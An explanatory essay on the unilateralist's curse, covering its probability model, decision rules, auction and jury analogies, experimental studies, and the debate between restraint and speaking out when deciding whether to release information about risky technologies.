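# The unilateralist's curse and when to withhold information about risky technologies

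## Why dangerous information comes out too often when anyone can release it

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of well-meaning people to take an action too often when each can take it alone, based on their own estimate of its value. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) introduces it with a hypothetical case. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne variant of the virus. Publishing the discovery would help people trying to build defences against such a virus, but also anyone who wanted to turn it into a weapon. Most of the scientists think the risk is too great, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details spread.

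The scientist who talked wanted what was best for everyone, as his colleagues did, and his judgment may have been no worse than theirs. They disagreed about whether publication would be best. Because the information would stay secret only if all of them kept quiet, the person with the most favourable opinion of publication decided the outcome.

Bostrom and his co-authors call it a unilateralist situation when each member of a group can carry out or block an action, whatever the others think. Publishing is an example, because one publication is enough to release the information and nobody can take it back. Suppose twenty advanced nations could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate aerosols. If nineteen decide against it and one goes ahead, the temperature falls for all twenty. Similarly, if several news outlets learn the name of a murder suspect whom the police have not yet charged, any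 one of them can print it, so the chance of publication rises with the number of journalists who have the name. The problem is milder when others can undo the action, but it remains, because they waste effort undoing it and may notice the damage late.

### The model

Suppose each of N agents can carry out an action whose true value V is positive if it would do good on balance and negative if it would do harm. Each agent wants to act if V is positive and hold back if it is negative, but none of them can see V. Each has only an estimate, equal to V plus a random error d, and acts if that estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and drawn from the same distribution F, where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x.

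Now suppose the action is in fact harmful, so that V is below zero. An agent acts by mistake when V + d comes out positive, which happens when d is larger than −V. The probability of that is 1 − F(−V), and the probability that the agent rightly holds back is F(−V). Because the errors are independent, all N agents hold back with probability F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one of them acts is what remains:

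1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and V = −1, so the harm is as large as a typical error in judging it. Then F(1) is about 0.841, and the formula gives the following results.

| Agents able to act | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Each agent has the same chance of making a mistake, about 16%, in every row of the table. The overall risk rises because more agents could make one. The chance that at least one agent makes a mistake is just under 50% with four agents and passes 50% with five, although Bostrom and his co-authors write that it passes 50% at four.

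An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), contains a short proof that the chance that somebody acts normally approaches certainty as the number of agents, N, grows. The probability that a single agent refrains, F(−V), is normally less than 1, so the probability that all N agents refrain, F(−V)^N, shrinks towards zero. The exception is an action so bad that no possible error could make it look good, which requires an upper limit on how wrong an agent can be.

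Normal errors have no such limit, but the chance of a mistaken action can rise very slowly as agents are added. At V = −3, five agents produce a mistaken action less than 1% of the time, and a hundred agents do so only about 13% of the time. At V = −0.5, the figure for five agents is 84%. The curse is therefore mostly a problem for moderately bad actions, which a sensible person could misjudge. What counts as moderately bad depends on how hard the action is to judge, because the probability depends on the size of V relative to the spread of the errors. At V = −1, doubling that spread raises the chance for five agents from 58% to 84%, the same as at V = −0.5 with the original spread.

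Every agent in the model acts for the common good, and the harm comes from honest disagreement about what that requires. The model therefore doesn't rely on selfishness, which people usually blame for reckless disclosure. Some people do release dangerous material for money or fame, but that problem would exist even with a single agent and would call for different remedies.

The model also assumes no bias. Each agent is as likely to underrate the action as to overrate it, and the average of many estimates would be right. Optimism would make mistaken action more likely, whether there were one agent or twenty. Pessimism helps less than one might expect. Suppose every agent underrates the action by half a standard deviation on average. At V = −1, each then has a 7% chance of acting by mistake, but the chance that at least one acts is still 29% with five agents and 75% with twenty. Some groups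 may be just pessimistic enough to roughly cancel the curse, though Bostrom and his co-authors suspect that such groups are rare.

An agent therefore cannot rule out the unilateralist's curse in his own case by examining his motives, or even by checking that his judgement is sound on average. The model describes agents like a careful, public-spirited scientist with a good record.

### One agent, a majority or everyone

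A rule that lets anyone act has an advantage when the action is good. At V = +1, each agent has a 16% chance of wrongly holding back, but the group misses the good action only if all five hold back, which happens about once in ten thousand times. Each agent is just as likely to misjudge a good action as an equally harmful one, but one mistaken optimist is enough to cause the harm, while it takes five mistaken pessimists to lose the benefit.

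How many agents must consent determines which kind of mistake the group makes. Here are three rules for the same five agents with the same errors.

| Rule | Harmful action (V = −1) goes ahead | Good action (V = +1) fails to happen |
|---|---|---|
| One agent is enough | 58% | 0.01% |
| A majority must agree | 3% | 3% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

Under the unanimity rule, any agent can block the action, so the figures swap and good actions fail as often as bad ones went ahead before. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. They illustrate it with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so Baldr is not released. They also cite the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some of those vetoes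 reflect national interest, but others may reflect a sincere but mistaken belief that the resolution would do harm.

The majority rule does so much better because three members must err in the same direction for it to fail. Even a rule that lets one arbitrary member decide (the paper's example is the tallest) would err only 16% of the time in either direction. When an action is harmful, five competent people who can each take it therefore do far worse than any one of them would as the sole decision-maker. If the five could pool everything they knew and act on the average of their estimates, the error rate would fall to a little over 1%.

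The first rule, letting anyone act, never blocks a good release, so it can still be the better rule where most of what people want to publish is worth publishing. By a rough calculation from the table, if good and bad actions are equally large, at +1 and −1, it beats a majority vote only where good actions outnumber bad ones by nearly eighteen to one. Ordinary scientific results may well meet that condition, but it is much less plausible for results that already worry several of the people who know them.

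The best decision rules require people to confer or vote, and for most decisions a group can extend the vote to everyone who will bear the consequences. The 2013 version of the paper explains why this fails for secrets like the HIV variant. Outsiders cannot judge whether releasing a discovery would be harmful without knowing what it is, and telling them would release it. Dangerous information therefore tends to fall under the rule that lets any one agent release it, whether or not anyone would have chosen that rule.

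### Auctions and juries

Bostrom and his co-authors took the idea from auction theory, where economists have long known of a winner's curse. Several bidders want an object that is worth about the same to all of them, but none knows exactly how much, so each makes an estimate. The estimates may be right on average, but the bidder with the highest one wins, and the highest estimate is probably too high. So the winner tends to overpay, and by more when there are more bidders. If the errors are standard normal, the highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the truth, and the highest of twenty is 1.87 above.

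A bidder who understands this asks a different question. Instead of "what do I think the object is worth?" he asks what it would be worth if his bid turned out to be the winning one, which would mean that everyone else had thought less of it. He then bids below his first estimate, a practice known as bid shading. (The counterpart for someone about to publish is the starting point of the case for restraint.)

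There is experimental evidence that people find this step hard. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), a paper on how people reason in such games, tabulates results from an experiment that the economists Charles Holt and Roger Sherman published in 1994, in which a buyer bids for an object and a seller accepts or refuses. In a design that exposes buyers to the winner's curse, the mean bid was 3.78, while correct reasoning leads to a bid of about 3. In a second design, where neglecting the same inference leads buyers to bid too low, the mean was 0.74 against a correct figure of about 1. In a control design where neglecting the inference causes neither error, the mean was 2.03, almost exactly the correct 2. The subjects could evidently bid well when they did not have to consider what they could infer from a bid being accepted. This finding is narrow, since it comes from buyers facing a single seller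 and is not direct evidence about scientists or publication, but it does suggest that people will not correct for the curse unprompted.

The winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse differ in who bears the loss. An auction winner wants the object for himself and bears the loss himself if he overpays. Someone who acts unilaterally is trying to benefit everyone, and if he is wrong, the loss falls on people who judged the matter correctly. This probably makes learning slower, because a firm that keeps overpaying at auction will see it in its accounts, whereas a scientist who releases something harmful may never find out about the harm it caused.

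This may seem to conflict with the familiar idea that groups judge better than individuals. The classic statement of that idea is the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. Bostrom and his co-authors describe it as a result about a group's average estimate, but in the original, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the group chooses between two options by majority vote. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the voters err independently, then larger groups choose correctly more often. The overview *Jury theorems* separates this claim, the growing-reliability thesis, from the stronger infallibility thesis, that the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows.

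The same five agents show why there is no contradiction. With V = −1, a lone agent errs 16% of the time. A majority of three errs 7% of the time and a majority of five 3%, as Condorcet would predict. If any member can act alone, the error rate instead rises to 40% for three agents and 58% for five. The agents and their opinions are the same in both cases, but a majority vote depends on the middle of the range of opinion, which settles near the truth as the group grows, while unilateral action depends on the top of the range, which moves away from it.

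Both results assume that people's errors are independent, which is open to dispute. Dietrich (2008) argues that no single notion of probability justifies both premises of Condorcet's theorem, competence and independence, and that under perhaps the most interesting notions, independence needs weakening. The same concern applies here, because people who know the same secret have often trained in the same field and read the same papers, so they may make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, any number of agents would behave like one, and the chance of a mistaken release would stay at 16%. Real groups of five presumably fall between 16% and 58%, so the table's figures for larger groups are best read as the chances when people judge independently.

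### The Australian rabbits

The one historical case that Bostrom and his co-authors treat as a clear failure of unilateral action is the introduction of rabbits to Australia, which did not involve releasing information. By their account, Australia had virtually no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, had a dozen or two sent from England for hunting, reportedly remarking that a few rabbits could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

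Later genetic work confirms Austin's part in this. In *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) compared DNA from 187 rabbits, 62 of them from the Australian mainland. Of those 62, 57 belonged to a single genetic group spread across thousands of kilometres, which the team traced to Austin's consignment of 24 animals. But Austin was far from the first to import rabbits. Five domestic rabbits had arrived in Sydney with the First Fleet in 1788, and at least 90 more importations followed over the next seventy years, according to KVIA's news report on the study. Those populations died out or did not spread. Austin's rabbits had wild ancestry, which the geneticists argue suited them to the Australian bush. By 1865 he claimed to have killed 20,000 on his estate.

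The example still shows that a single release can be enough, and that the harm falls on people who had no part in it. But it is a weaker example of the curse than it looks. In the model, one over-optimist acts while many others judge correctly and hold back. In Australia, many people had already released or kept rabbits with little harm, and seventy years of experience seemed to support Austin's view that a few more would not matter. He overlooked the difference between tame and wild rabbits, which probably nobody else was considering either. That looks more like an error the whole colony shared than the most optimistic of many independent estimates, and a majority vote in 1859 might well have approved the shipment.

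### Technical detail, warning and strategic analysis

Information about a dangerous technology can do harm in several different ways. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) is the source of the standard vocabulary. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He catalogues the harms but does not try to weigh them against the benefits of openness. He remarks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist, since the dangers of ignorance are often greater.

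Some of his categories concern the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without specifics. The idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb may be all the guidance a capable team needs, and merely showing that something is possible can prompt others to work on it. An attention hazard can arise even when the idea is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has a vast number of methods to search through, and loud public worry about one of them shortens the search. Clumsy attempts at suppression can do the same, because an adversary who notices them will infer that there is something worth finding.

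With these categories in hand, one can separate three kinds of disclosure that people often run together under the heading of "publishing dangerous information".

Technical detail is information about how to make the dangerous thing, which for the HIV variant would be the genetic changes and the laboratory procedure. It is mainly a data hazard, and how bad it is depends on who might use it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) observe in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that if the likely misusers are few and highly skilled, an easily discovered fact is fairly safe to share, since they probably have it or soon will. If there are many unskilled misusers, most of them may never have found even an easy fact on their own. They add that a detail matters more when it is the hardest one to find.

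The HIV scientists could warn that an air-transmissible variant is possible and urge governments to prepare, while keeping the recipe to themselves. Defenders gain most from such a warning, because nobody prepares for a threat they have not heard of. The warning still carries an idea hazard, and an attention hazard as it spreads. Lewis and his co-authors give two cases in which this seems to have happened. The public repudiation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols led Japan to conclude that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme. These cases show that a warning can inspire the wrong people, but not how often it does. Lewis and his co-authors give equal attention to the harms of secrecy, which can hamper an emergency response or leave well-meaning people to cause an accident they had no reason to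 expect.

Strategic analysis examines how rivals are likely to behave towards a dangerous technology. Suppose one of the scientists writes an essay arguing that several governments will start weapons programmes none of them wanted, because each fears that the others will turn the virus into a weapon. The essay contains no genetic sequence or procedure, and its readers may have known about the virus for years. Any harm it did would come from changing what the governments expect of one another.

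Bostrom describes several ways that can happen. An enemy hazard is information that strengthens an enemy or potential enemy, such as a frank account of one side's weaknesses. A commitment hazard arises when knowledge weakens someone's ability to commit credibly to a course of action. Bostrom suggests that the superpowers may have kept their Cold War postures somewhat ambiguous for reasons like this, since a threat that leaves something to chance loses its force once everyone knows how a crisis would go. A norm hazard arises when good behaviour depends on people expecting it from each other, so that a true report can destroy it. People who learn that their society is corrupt, for example, have less reason to stay honest. Similarly, a government that was holding back might stop doing so if it read that its rivals were not holding back. But strategic analysis can also have the opposite effect,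 by showing all sides that they are heading for an outcome none of them wants.

Warnings, technical detail and strategic analysis can be published separately. Someone might consistently publish a warning and withhold the technical detail, and the model applies to each decision separately, with its own true value and its own spread of errors. For technical detail, the publisher mainly has to estimate what a hostile reader could do with it. Strategic analysis, such as an essay on why companies or states might race one another to build advanced AI, need not contain any instructions for building anything. The publisher has to guess how rivals will react to the essay and to the knowledge that the others have read it. Estimates of those reactions are likely to vary more widely, which makes the curse stronger if publication is harmful on balance. How easily one person can publish does not show whether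 publication is harmful.

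## The case for restraint

Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy they call the principle of conformity. They advise anyone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation to "reduce your likelihood of unilaterally undertaking or spoiling the initiative" enough to lift the curse. By their definition, a policy lifts the curse if one would expect in advance that the curse would produce neither too many actions nor too few when everyone in such situations follows the policy.

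The principle does not ban a scientist from publishing something his colleagues would have kept quiet, but he needs a more favourable estimate of its value before he does. How much more favourable depends on how many others could publish. In the veto version of the curse, the principle makes a lone objector more reluctant to block something the rest want.

### Why hold back

The case for the principle is strongest when an action is hard to undo, as publication is. Once a scientist publishes, he has permanently settled the question for himself and everyone else who had the information. Waiting does harm when defenders need the warning, but he can still publish later if he learns something that changes his mind.

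More careful estimation helps only to a degree, because any guess about what strangers will do with a discovery contains some error. Good intentions and sound judgement do not protect against the curse, so a conscientious scientist who is alone in wanting to publish has reason to doubt his estimate.

Some decisions have a safeguard that makes this doubt unnecessary. In *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but asks how often individuals need to act on it. He imagines a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug but also flags possible side effects. Many rivals are running similar searches, so the researcher is somewhat like an over-optimistic bidder. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on anyway, because the later stages of drug development exist largely to catch such problems.

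Once dangerous information is out, there is no later stage at which to stop it. Armstrong would reserve individual restraint for cases like this, where society has not already built in protection: small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He adds that people have little data on rare disasters and must rely on models, so their estimates differ widely and the curse gets worse.

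### Sharing reasons

The most direct way to comply is for everyone who could act to share what they know, which is also the most accurate method in the model. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the collective deliberation model.

Researchers may struggle to agree on whether to release risky information before one of them acts. Talking takes time, and people who have made the same discovery in different laboratories may not know about one another. If they have to circulate the dangerous details to find one another, they have already spread the information they were supposed to be deciding whether to release. Even people who have heard all the evidence and discussed it at length often still disagree about whether a project is worth the risk.

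A theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976 seems to rule out that last kind of disagreement. It concerns two people who start from the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either has seen any evidence, and who then revise them by the rules of probability. If each knows the other's current probability for some claim, knows that the other knows his, and so on without end, then their probabilities must be equal. Roughly, a colleague's disagreement is evidence that he has seen something important, so each must revise his own probability when he learns of it.

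Scientists could remove the curse just by exchanging honest probabilities if they started from the same priors and their estimates became common knowledge. But real scientists may well have different priors, and there is no agreed reason why rational people must share them. Making their honest estimates common knowledge would also be about as hard as sharing their evidence.

### Correcting one's own estimate

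An agent who cannot consult anyone can still allow for the curse, as a careful bidder allows for the winner's curse. Suppose the true values of actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that good and bad actions are equally common. An agent who knows only that his own estimate is positive should think it 75% likely that the action would do good. If he then learned that four equally competent colleagues had all made negative estimates, he should lower that to about 11%.

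Someone deciding whether to release information about a risky technology does not know whether the others who have it will hold back, but his choice matters only if they all do. If anyone else releases the information, it is out whatever he does. So he can safely assume that the others have held back, and ask what releasing it would be worth in that case.

Suppose two agents make estimates x and y, each equal to V plus an error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best guess of V from x alone is x/2, halfway between the estimate and the prior average of zero. The best guess from both is (x + y)/3.

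Each agent acts if his estimate is above some threshold T. An agent whose estimate is exactly T should be indifferent. If the action were still worth something to him in the decisive case, T would be too high, and if it were worth less than nothing, T would be too low. The right threshold therefore solves

E[V | x = T, y < T] = 0

Because the best guess from both estimates is (x + y)/3, this holds when y, in the cases where it falls below T, averages −T. Given x = T, the other estimate has a normal distribution with mean T/2 and variance 3/2, of which 1/2 comes from the remaining uncertainty about V and 1 from the other agent's error. Discarding the cases where y is above T lowers its mean to

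T/2 − √(3/2) × f(a)/F(a), where a = T/√6

Here F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, as before, and f is their density. Setting this expression equal to −T and rearranging gives

T = √(2/3) × f(a)/F(a)

which has the solution T = 0.54. An estimate of 0.54 taken alone suggests that the action is worth about 0.27. The assumption that the other agent's estimate was below 0.54 takes off the same 0.27, leaving zero.

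For N agents, the 2013 version of the paper by Bostrom and colleagues gives the general rule, which is to choose the T that maximises

∫ V P(V) [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV

P(V) is the prior, and the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one agent acts when the true value is V. The optimal threshold is about 1 for four agents. The table covers other group sizes and compares agents who act on any positive estimate with agents who use the corrected threshold.

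| Agents | Corrected threshold | Harmful action (V = −1) goes ahead: uncorrected | Corrected | Good action (V = +1) fails to happen: uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 29% | 12% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 49.9% | 9% | 0.06% | 6% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 58% | 8% | 0.01% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 82% | 6% | under 0.001% | 3% |

With restraint, a group of five agents misses 5% of good actions, up from almost none, but it takes the harmful action 8% of the time instead of 58%. Adding members now makes both kinds of mistake rarer, whereas without the correction it made the harmful action more likely.

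### What the calculation assumes

Agents can use the threshold without communicating, because each can calculate the same number alone. But each agent needs to know how many others could act, how the true values of such actions are distributed and how large people's errors tend to be. Each also has to assume that the errors are independent and that the others are doing the same calculation. Bostrom and his co-authors acknowledge that real agents will be unsure of most of this, and that allowing for this uncertainty makes the model much more complicated.

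The assumption about the other agents is odd, because an agent should be more cautious when the others are less so. Suppose, in the two-agent case, that the other agent acts on any positive estimate. If he holds back, his estimate must have been negative, which is stronger evidence against acting than an estimate merely below 0.54, so the first agent's best threshold rises to 0.84. But if the other agent foresees this and treats the first agent's inaction as weaker evidence, his own best threshold is only 0.41. The first agent's best reply to that is 0.61, the other's best reply is then 0.51, and the thresholds converge on 0.54. The 2013 version cites a result of Armstrong's that explains why they can settle there. Since all the agents want the same thing, no agent can improve on the best shared rule for the group by departing from it alone.

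*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, follows the same regress in a harsher setting, where each scientist gets only a yes-or-no impression of whether a paper would do good. Suppose these impressions are right 75% of the time and everyone with a favourable one publishes. A scientist's choice then matters only if nobody else publishes, which means that all the others had unfavourable impressions. With five scientists, the chance that the paper would do good is then about 4% even if his own impression is favourable, so he keeps quiet. But if they all reason this way, they all keep quiet regardless of their impressions. He then learns nothing from the others' silence, so he may as well trust his own impression and publish if it is favourable.

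Scientists can reduce the risk if each one with a favourable impression publishes only some of the time, which in a group of fifteen means with a probability of about 15%. This lowers the chance of releasing a harmful paper from 99% to about 43%. That is still poor compared with a majority vote among the same fifteen, which would be wrong less than 2% of the time. The normal model gave better results because its agents could wait for unusually strong evidence, whereas a scientist with only a yes or no cannot tell strong evidence from weak.

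Some people will also ignore the correction altogether. If four of the five agents use the threshold of 1.13 and the fifth acts on any positive estimate, the harmful action goes ahead about 21% of the time, down from 58% when none of the five makes the correction. Most of the remaining risk comes from the fifth agent.

### Whether people can reason this way

To make the correction, the agent has to imagine everyone else declining to act and work out what to infer from that. Economists have tested this ability for decades, with mixed results.

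The auction evidence is discouraging because, on average, experimental subjects bid no better than a buyer who draws no inference from having his bid accepted. *Cursed Rationalizability* compares the bids in Holt and Sherman's experiment with those of such an imaginary buyer. He would bid 3.56 in the design that exposes him to the winner's curse and 0.81 in the opposite design. Both bids are closer to the correct figures than the subjects' average bids were.

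Jury experiments look more hopeful. If a jury must be unanimous to convict, any juror can acquit unilaterally. A juror's vote then matters only if all the others have voted guilty, and their votes are evidence of guilt. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worked out in 1998 that a juror who reasons this way will sometimes vote to convict even though his own evidence points to innocence.

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested this with groups of three and six. Some groups needed a majority to "convict" and others needed unanimity, and some could discuss the case before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted to "convict" against their own private evidence, roughly as the theory predicts. But unanimity produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, while Feddersen and Pesendorfer had expected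 more. Subjects adjusted their votes in the predicted direction, but less precisely than the theory assumes.

Subjects in these experiments usually know exactly how reliable their evidence is, but someone deciding whether to disclose a dangerous discovery never does. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, removed the stated probabilities and found that people could still vote strategically. Ward (2019), in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, describes subjects in the existing jury experiments as acting largely as theory predicts, which would imply that they think about when their vote would decide the outcome.

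It may not imply that much, because someone can vote against his own evidence for other reasons. Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, designed a voting experiment to isolate the inference. Each subject voted alongside computers that followed set rules, so nobody had to guess how other people think. For example, suppose two computers always vote red when a hidden ball is red, but sometimes also vote red when it is blue. A third voter's choice matters only if the computers disagree, which can happen only if the ball is blue. He should therefore vote blue, even if most of the balls are red.

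In Esponda and Vespa's experiment, between 50% and 80% of subjects behaved non-optimally, depending on the feedback they received, and neither experience nor hints corrected this. Esponda and Vespa then ran a sequential version with new subjects, who saw the computers' votes before casting their own. The information was just as valuable as before, but now most subjects used it correctly. So subjects could draw conclusions from other voters' choices, but found it hard when they had to imagine those choices.

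Later experiments fit this pattern. In theory, a strategic jury should behave the same whether its members vote at the same time or one after another, but *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* finds significantly different behaviour between the two. In a separate study of how people update their beliefs, Aina, Amelio and Bruett attribute part of the difficulty to a tendency to treat hypothetical signals as less informative than real ones.

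This distinction has practical value for someone with a dangerous secret. If he learns that three other groups found the same thing two years ago and kept it to themselves, he is much more likely to take their actual restraint into account than the possible restraint of people he has never heard of. He still has to consider other explanations for their silence, such as that they never saw why the finding mattered.

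Practice in a real market may help more than practice in a laboratory. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* cites a 2003 study by Kenneth Hendricks and colleagues in which firms bid in US federal auctions with impressive rationality. But those firms made the same kind of decision repeatedly and bore the consequences of their own mistakes, which is rarely true of scientists with a dangerous discovery.

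### Experiments on the curse itself

In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested the unilateralist's curse directly, in eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847 more. (The lead author, Joshua Lewis, is not the Lewis of the biotechnology paper.) Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to written scenarios, while members of the public played games for money. In every case, any one person could impose a risky event on the whole group, and everyone had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it.

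The participants usually imposed events too often. Many were willing to act when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But people also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes declined to impose an event that looked worthwhile. This reluctance reduced the excess when only a few people could impose and they knew the stakes were high.

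The fifth experiment shows how little people adjust for the size of the group. Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation from July 2025, reconstructs the game. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B, and the group opens A unless at least one member chooses B. Each member gets a private hint with a stated reliability between 51% and 100%, and has to decide in advance how reliable a hint in favour of B must be before acting on it.

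Baldava fitted simple formulas to the results, so these figures are approximate. In a group of three playing for one cent, the average person demanded a hint that was about 76% reliable, almost exactly the 75% that correct reasoning requires. With a dollar at stake, the average rose to about 80%, which is too cautious. In a group of forty playing for a cent, people still demanded only about 77%, while the correct figure was 96%. If all forty used the 77% standard when the prize was in A, they would open box B by mistake about nine times in ten, compared with about once in twenty at the correct standard.

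Freitas-Groff, in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, suggests that people may already conform about as much as the curse requires, without knowing why, in which case a conscious principle of conformity would make them conform too much. Judging by the simulation's figures, he may be right about groups of three people with something at stake, but in groups of forty, instinct seems to produce far less conformity than the curse requires. Small games with cash prizes are only a rough guide to how someone would treat a lethal virus, where the dread of responsibility might be far stronger. Still, a dangerous discovery that dozens of laboratories could publish is much more like the larger group, and the fear of responsibility is probably weaker there too, since each laboratory can expect another to publish anyway.

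### Deferring without changing one's mind

Bostrom and his co-authors accept that the threshold calculation is usually infeasible for people, who have limited powers of reasoning and rarely face a decision whose value is a single number. They argue that simple norms can take its place. Under the approach they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought," an agent leaves the decision to the group but keeps his own opinion of what would be best.

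"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" starts with a deliberately silly rule: only the tallest person able to act may do so, and only if he thinks it would do good. This removes the curse because the tallest person is no more likely than anyone else to be an optimist. In the paper's comparison for five agents, the rule performs nearly as well as the corrected threshold, without requiring anyone to know about priors or error distributions. Even an arbitrary way of choosing who decides therefore avoids most of the harm. However, the rule doesn't prevent the tallest person's own mistakes, and no group is likely to adopt it.

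They then offer three more serious norms. One is to defer to existing institutions, such as laws, customs or a journal's procedure for screening risky papers, wherever universal deference to them would lift the curse. An advantage is that people often accept these institutions already. But an institution may be biased, and national laws can move the problem up a level, because if each country decides for itself whether to allow a kind of research, the most permissive country in effect decides for the world.

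Another norm is to promote a majority vote among those able to act, follow the result and encourage others to do the same. Voting does very well in the model, as the earlier comparison of rules showed, but it is hard to decide who should vote. A vote limited to people capable of acting excludes anyone who judged the project a bad idea early on and never developed the capability, which tilts the result towards enthusiasts. It also excludes everyone who would suffer the consequences but could not act. There is also a case for excluding some people who could act. If one of five nations wants a vote on cooling the planet but intends to go ahead whatever the outcome, the other four may reasonably refuse to count its vote.

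When no vote is possible, an agent can imagine one and act only if he thinks a majority of those able to act would be in favour. An imagined vote needs no communication, and it can even include people who must not learn the secret. The 2013 version suggests that the HIV scientists could imagine outsiders who knew about the virus and ask whether most of them would want it revealed to a world that did not know.

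How well an imagined vote works depends on how much the agent knows about other people's views. Bostrom and his co-authors say that it will restrain optimists who realise they are optimists. In their model, an agent who knows only his own estimate cannot realise this. If his estimate is even slightly positive, he should expect most of the others to have positive estimates too, so he will imagine a vote in favour and go ahead as he would have anyway. He needs evidence about the others, such as what they have said about similar cases or the fact that they have known for a long time and done nothing.

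The norms do not depend on a particular moral theory. A rule consequentialist, who judges acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, could treat them as genuine moral principles, and someone with a different theory could treat them as practical aids to serving the common good. Bostrom and his co-authors compare this with Joseph Raz's account of legal authority, which holds that a person has reason to obey an authority if obeying makes him more likely to do what he already had reason to do.

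They expect the best norm in practice to combine institutions, votes and imagined votes, with the choice among them depending on what laws exist and how easily the people involved can communicate. Each of these is much easier for an agent to use than the threshold, since he no longer has to estimate the spread of other people's errors or work out their best response to his own rule. But he still has to notice that other people could make the same decision, and the forty-person games suggest that this is easy to overlook even when the experimenter has told everyone how many players there are.

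## The case for speaking out

The case against the principle of conformity starts with people who did good by defying those around them. Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors in a Vienna maternity ward wash their hands when much of his profession saw no need. Harriet Tubman broke the law to lead enslaved people to freedom, and Oskar Schindler saved his Jewish workers from the Nazis. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that a computer warning of an American missile attack was a false alarm. If they had taken disagreement as a reason to hold back, many more people might have died.

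Proponents of speaking out think dissenters already face too much pressure to stay quiet. People often go along with a group that is plainly wrong, as the psychologist Solomon Asch found in the 1950s when he asked them to compare the lengths of lines. They also don't want to let down their friends or their side. Those who speak up anyway may lose funding or promotion, and some have faced prison or execution. A general rule of deference would add to this pressure, even in the many fields where a mistake does little damage. On this view, anyone who wants information withheld should have to explain what harm releasing it would do, rather than appeal to the dangers of acting alone.

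Armstrong makes a similar point about business. Innovators in a market economy pursue projects that most people think are worthless, and most of those projects probably are. An entrepreneur should take the unilateralist's curse as a warning that he is likely to fail, but society still gains by encouraging him to try.

Critics of the principle also claim that people already understand the danger in the few fields that need special caution, such as weapons technology, and that little of that danger comes from well-meaning individuals. This is the least convincing part of their case, because the curse is strongest for harms that a sensible person could miss, and institutions can miss those too. Armstrong cites leaded petrol, which did enormous damage because governments in the 1920s could not detect or control pollution.

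The heroic examples also support speaking out less than they seem to. Slaveholders and Nazis were not trying to serve the common good, so their opposition gave Tubman and Schindler no reason to doubt themselves. Petrov held back an alarm that others might have acted on, so he is a poor model for someone who wants to publish. Semmelweis fits best, since his colleagues presumably wanted their patients to live. But he could try hand-washing on one ward and count the deaths, and the hospital could have stopped it at any time. His case supports independent judgement where people can test an idea and reverse it, which is rarely possible with a dangerous secret.

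### What history says about the principle

Bostrom and colleagues concede much of the historical point. They write that it is far from clear that the world would have been better off if everyone had followed the principle of conformity in the past. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries were hostile and whose institutions tried to suppress them.

The 2013 version of the paper made the concession more bluntly, using the example of Galileo. On a plain reading of the principle, he should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the earth goes round the sun. Bostrom and colleagues called this "embarrassing for our argumentation." In a footnote, they questioned whether Galileo had been in a unilateralist situation, since it was unclear whether many others could have done what he did or whether everyone involved cared only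 about the common good. The published version keeps the concession but replaces Galileo with a modern whistleblower.

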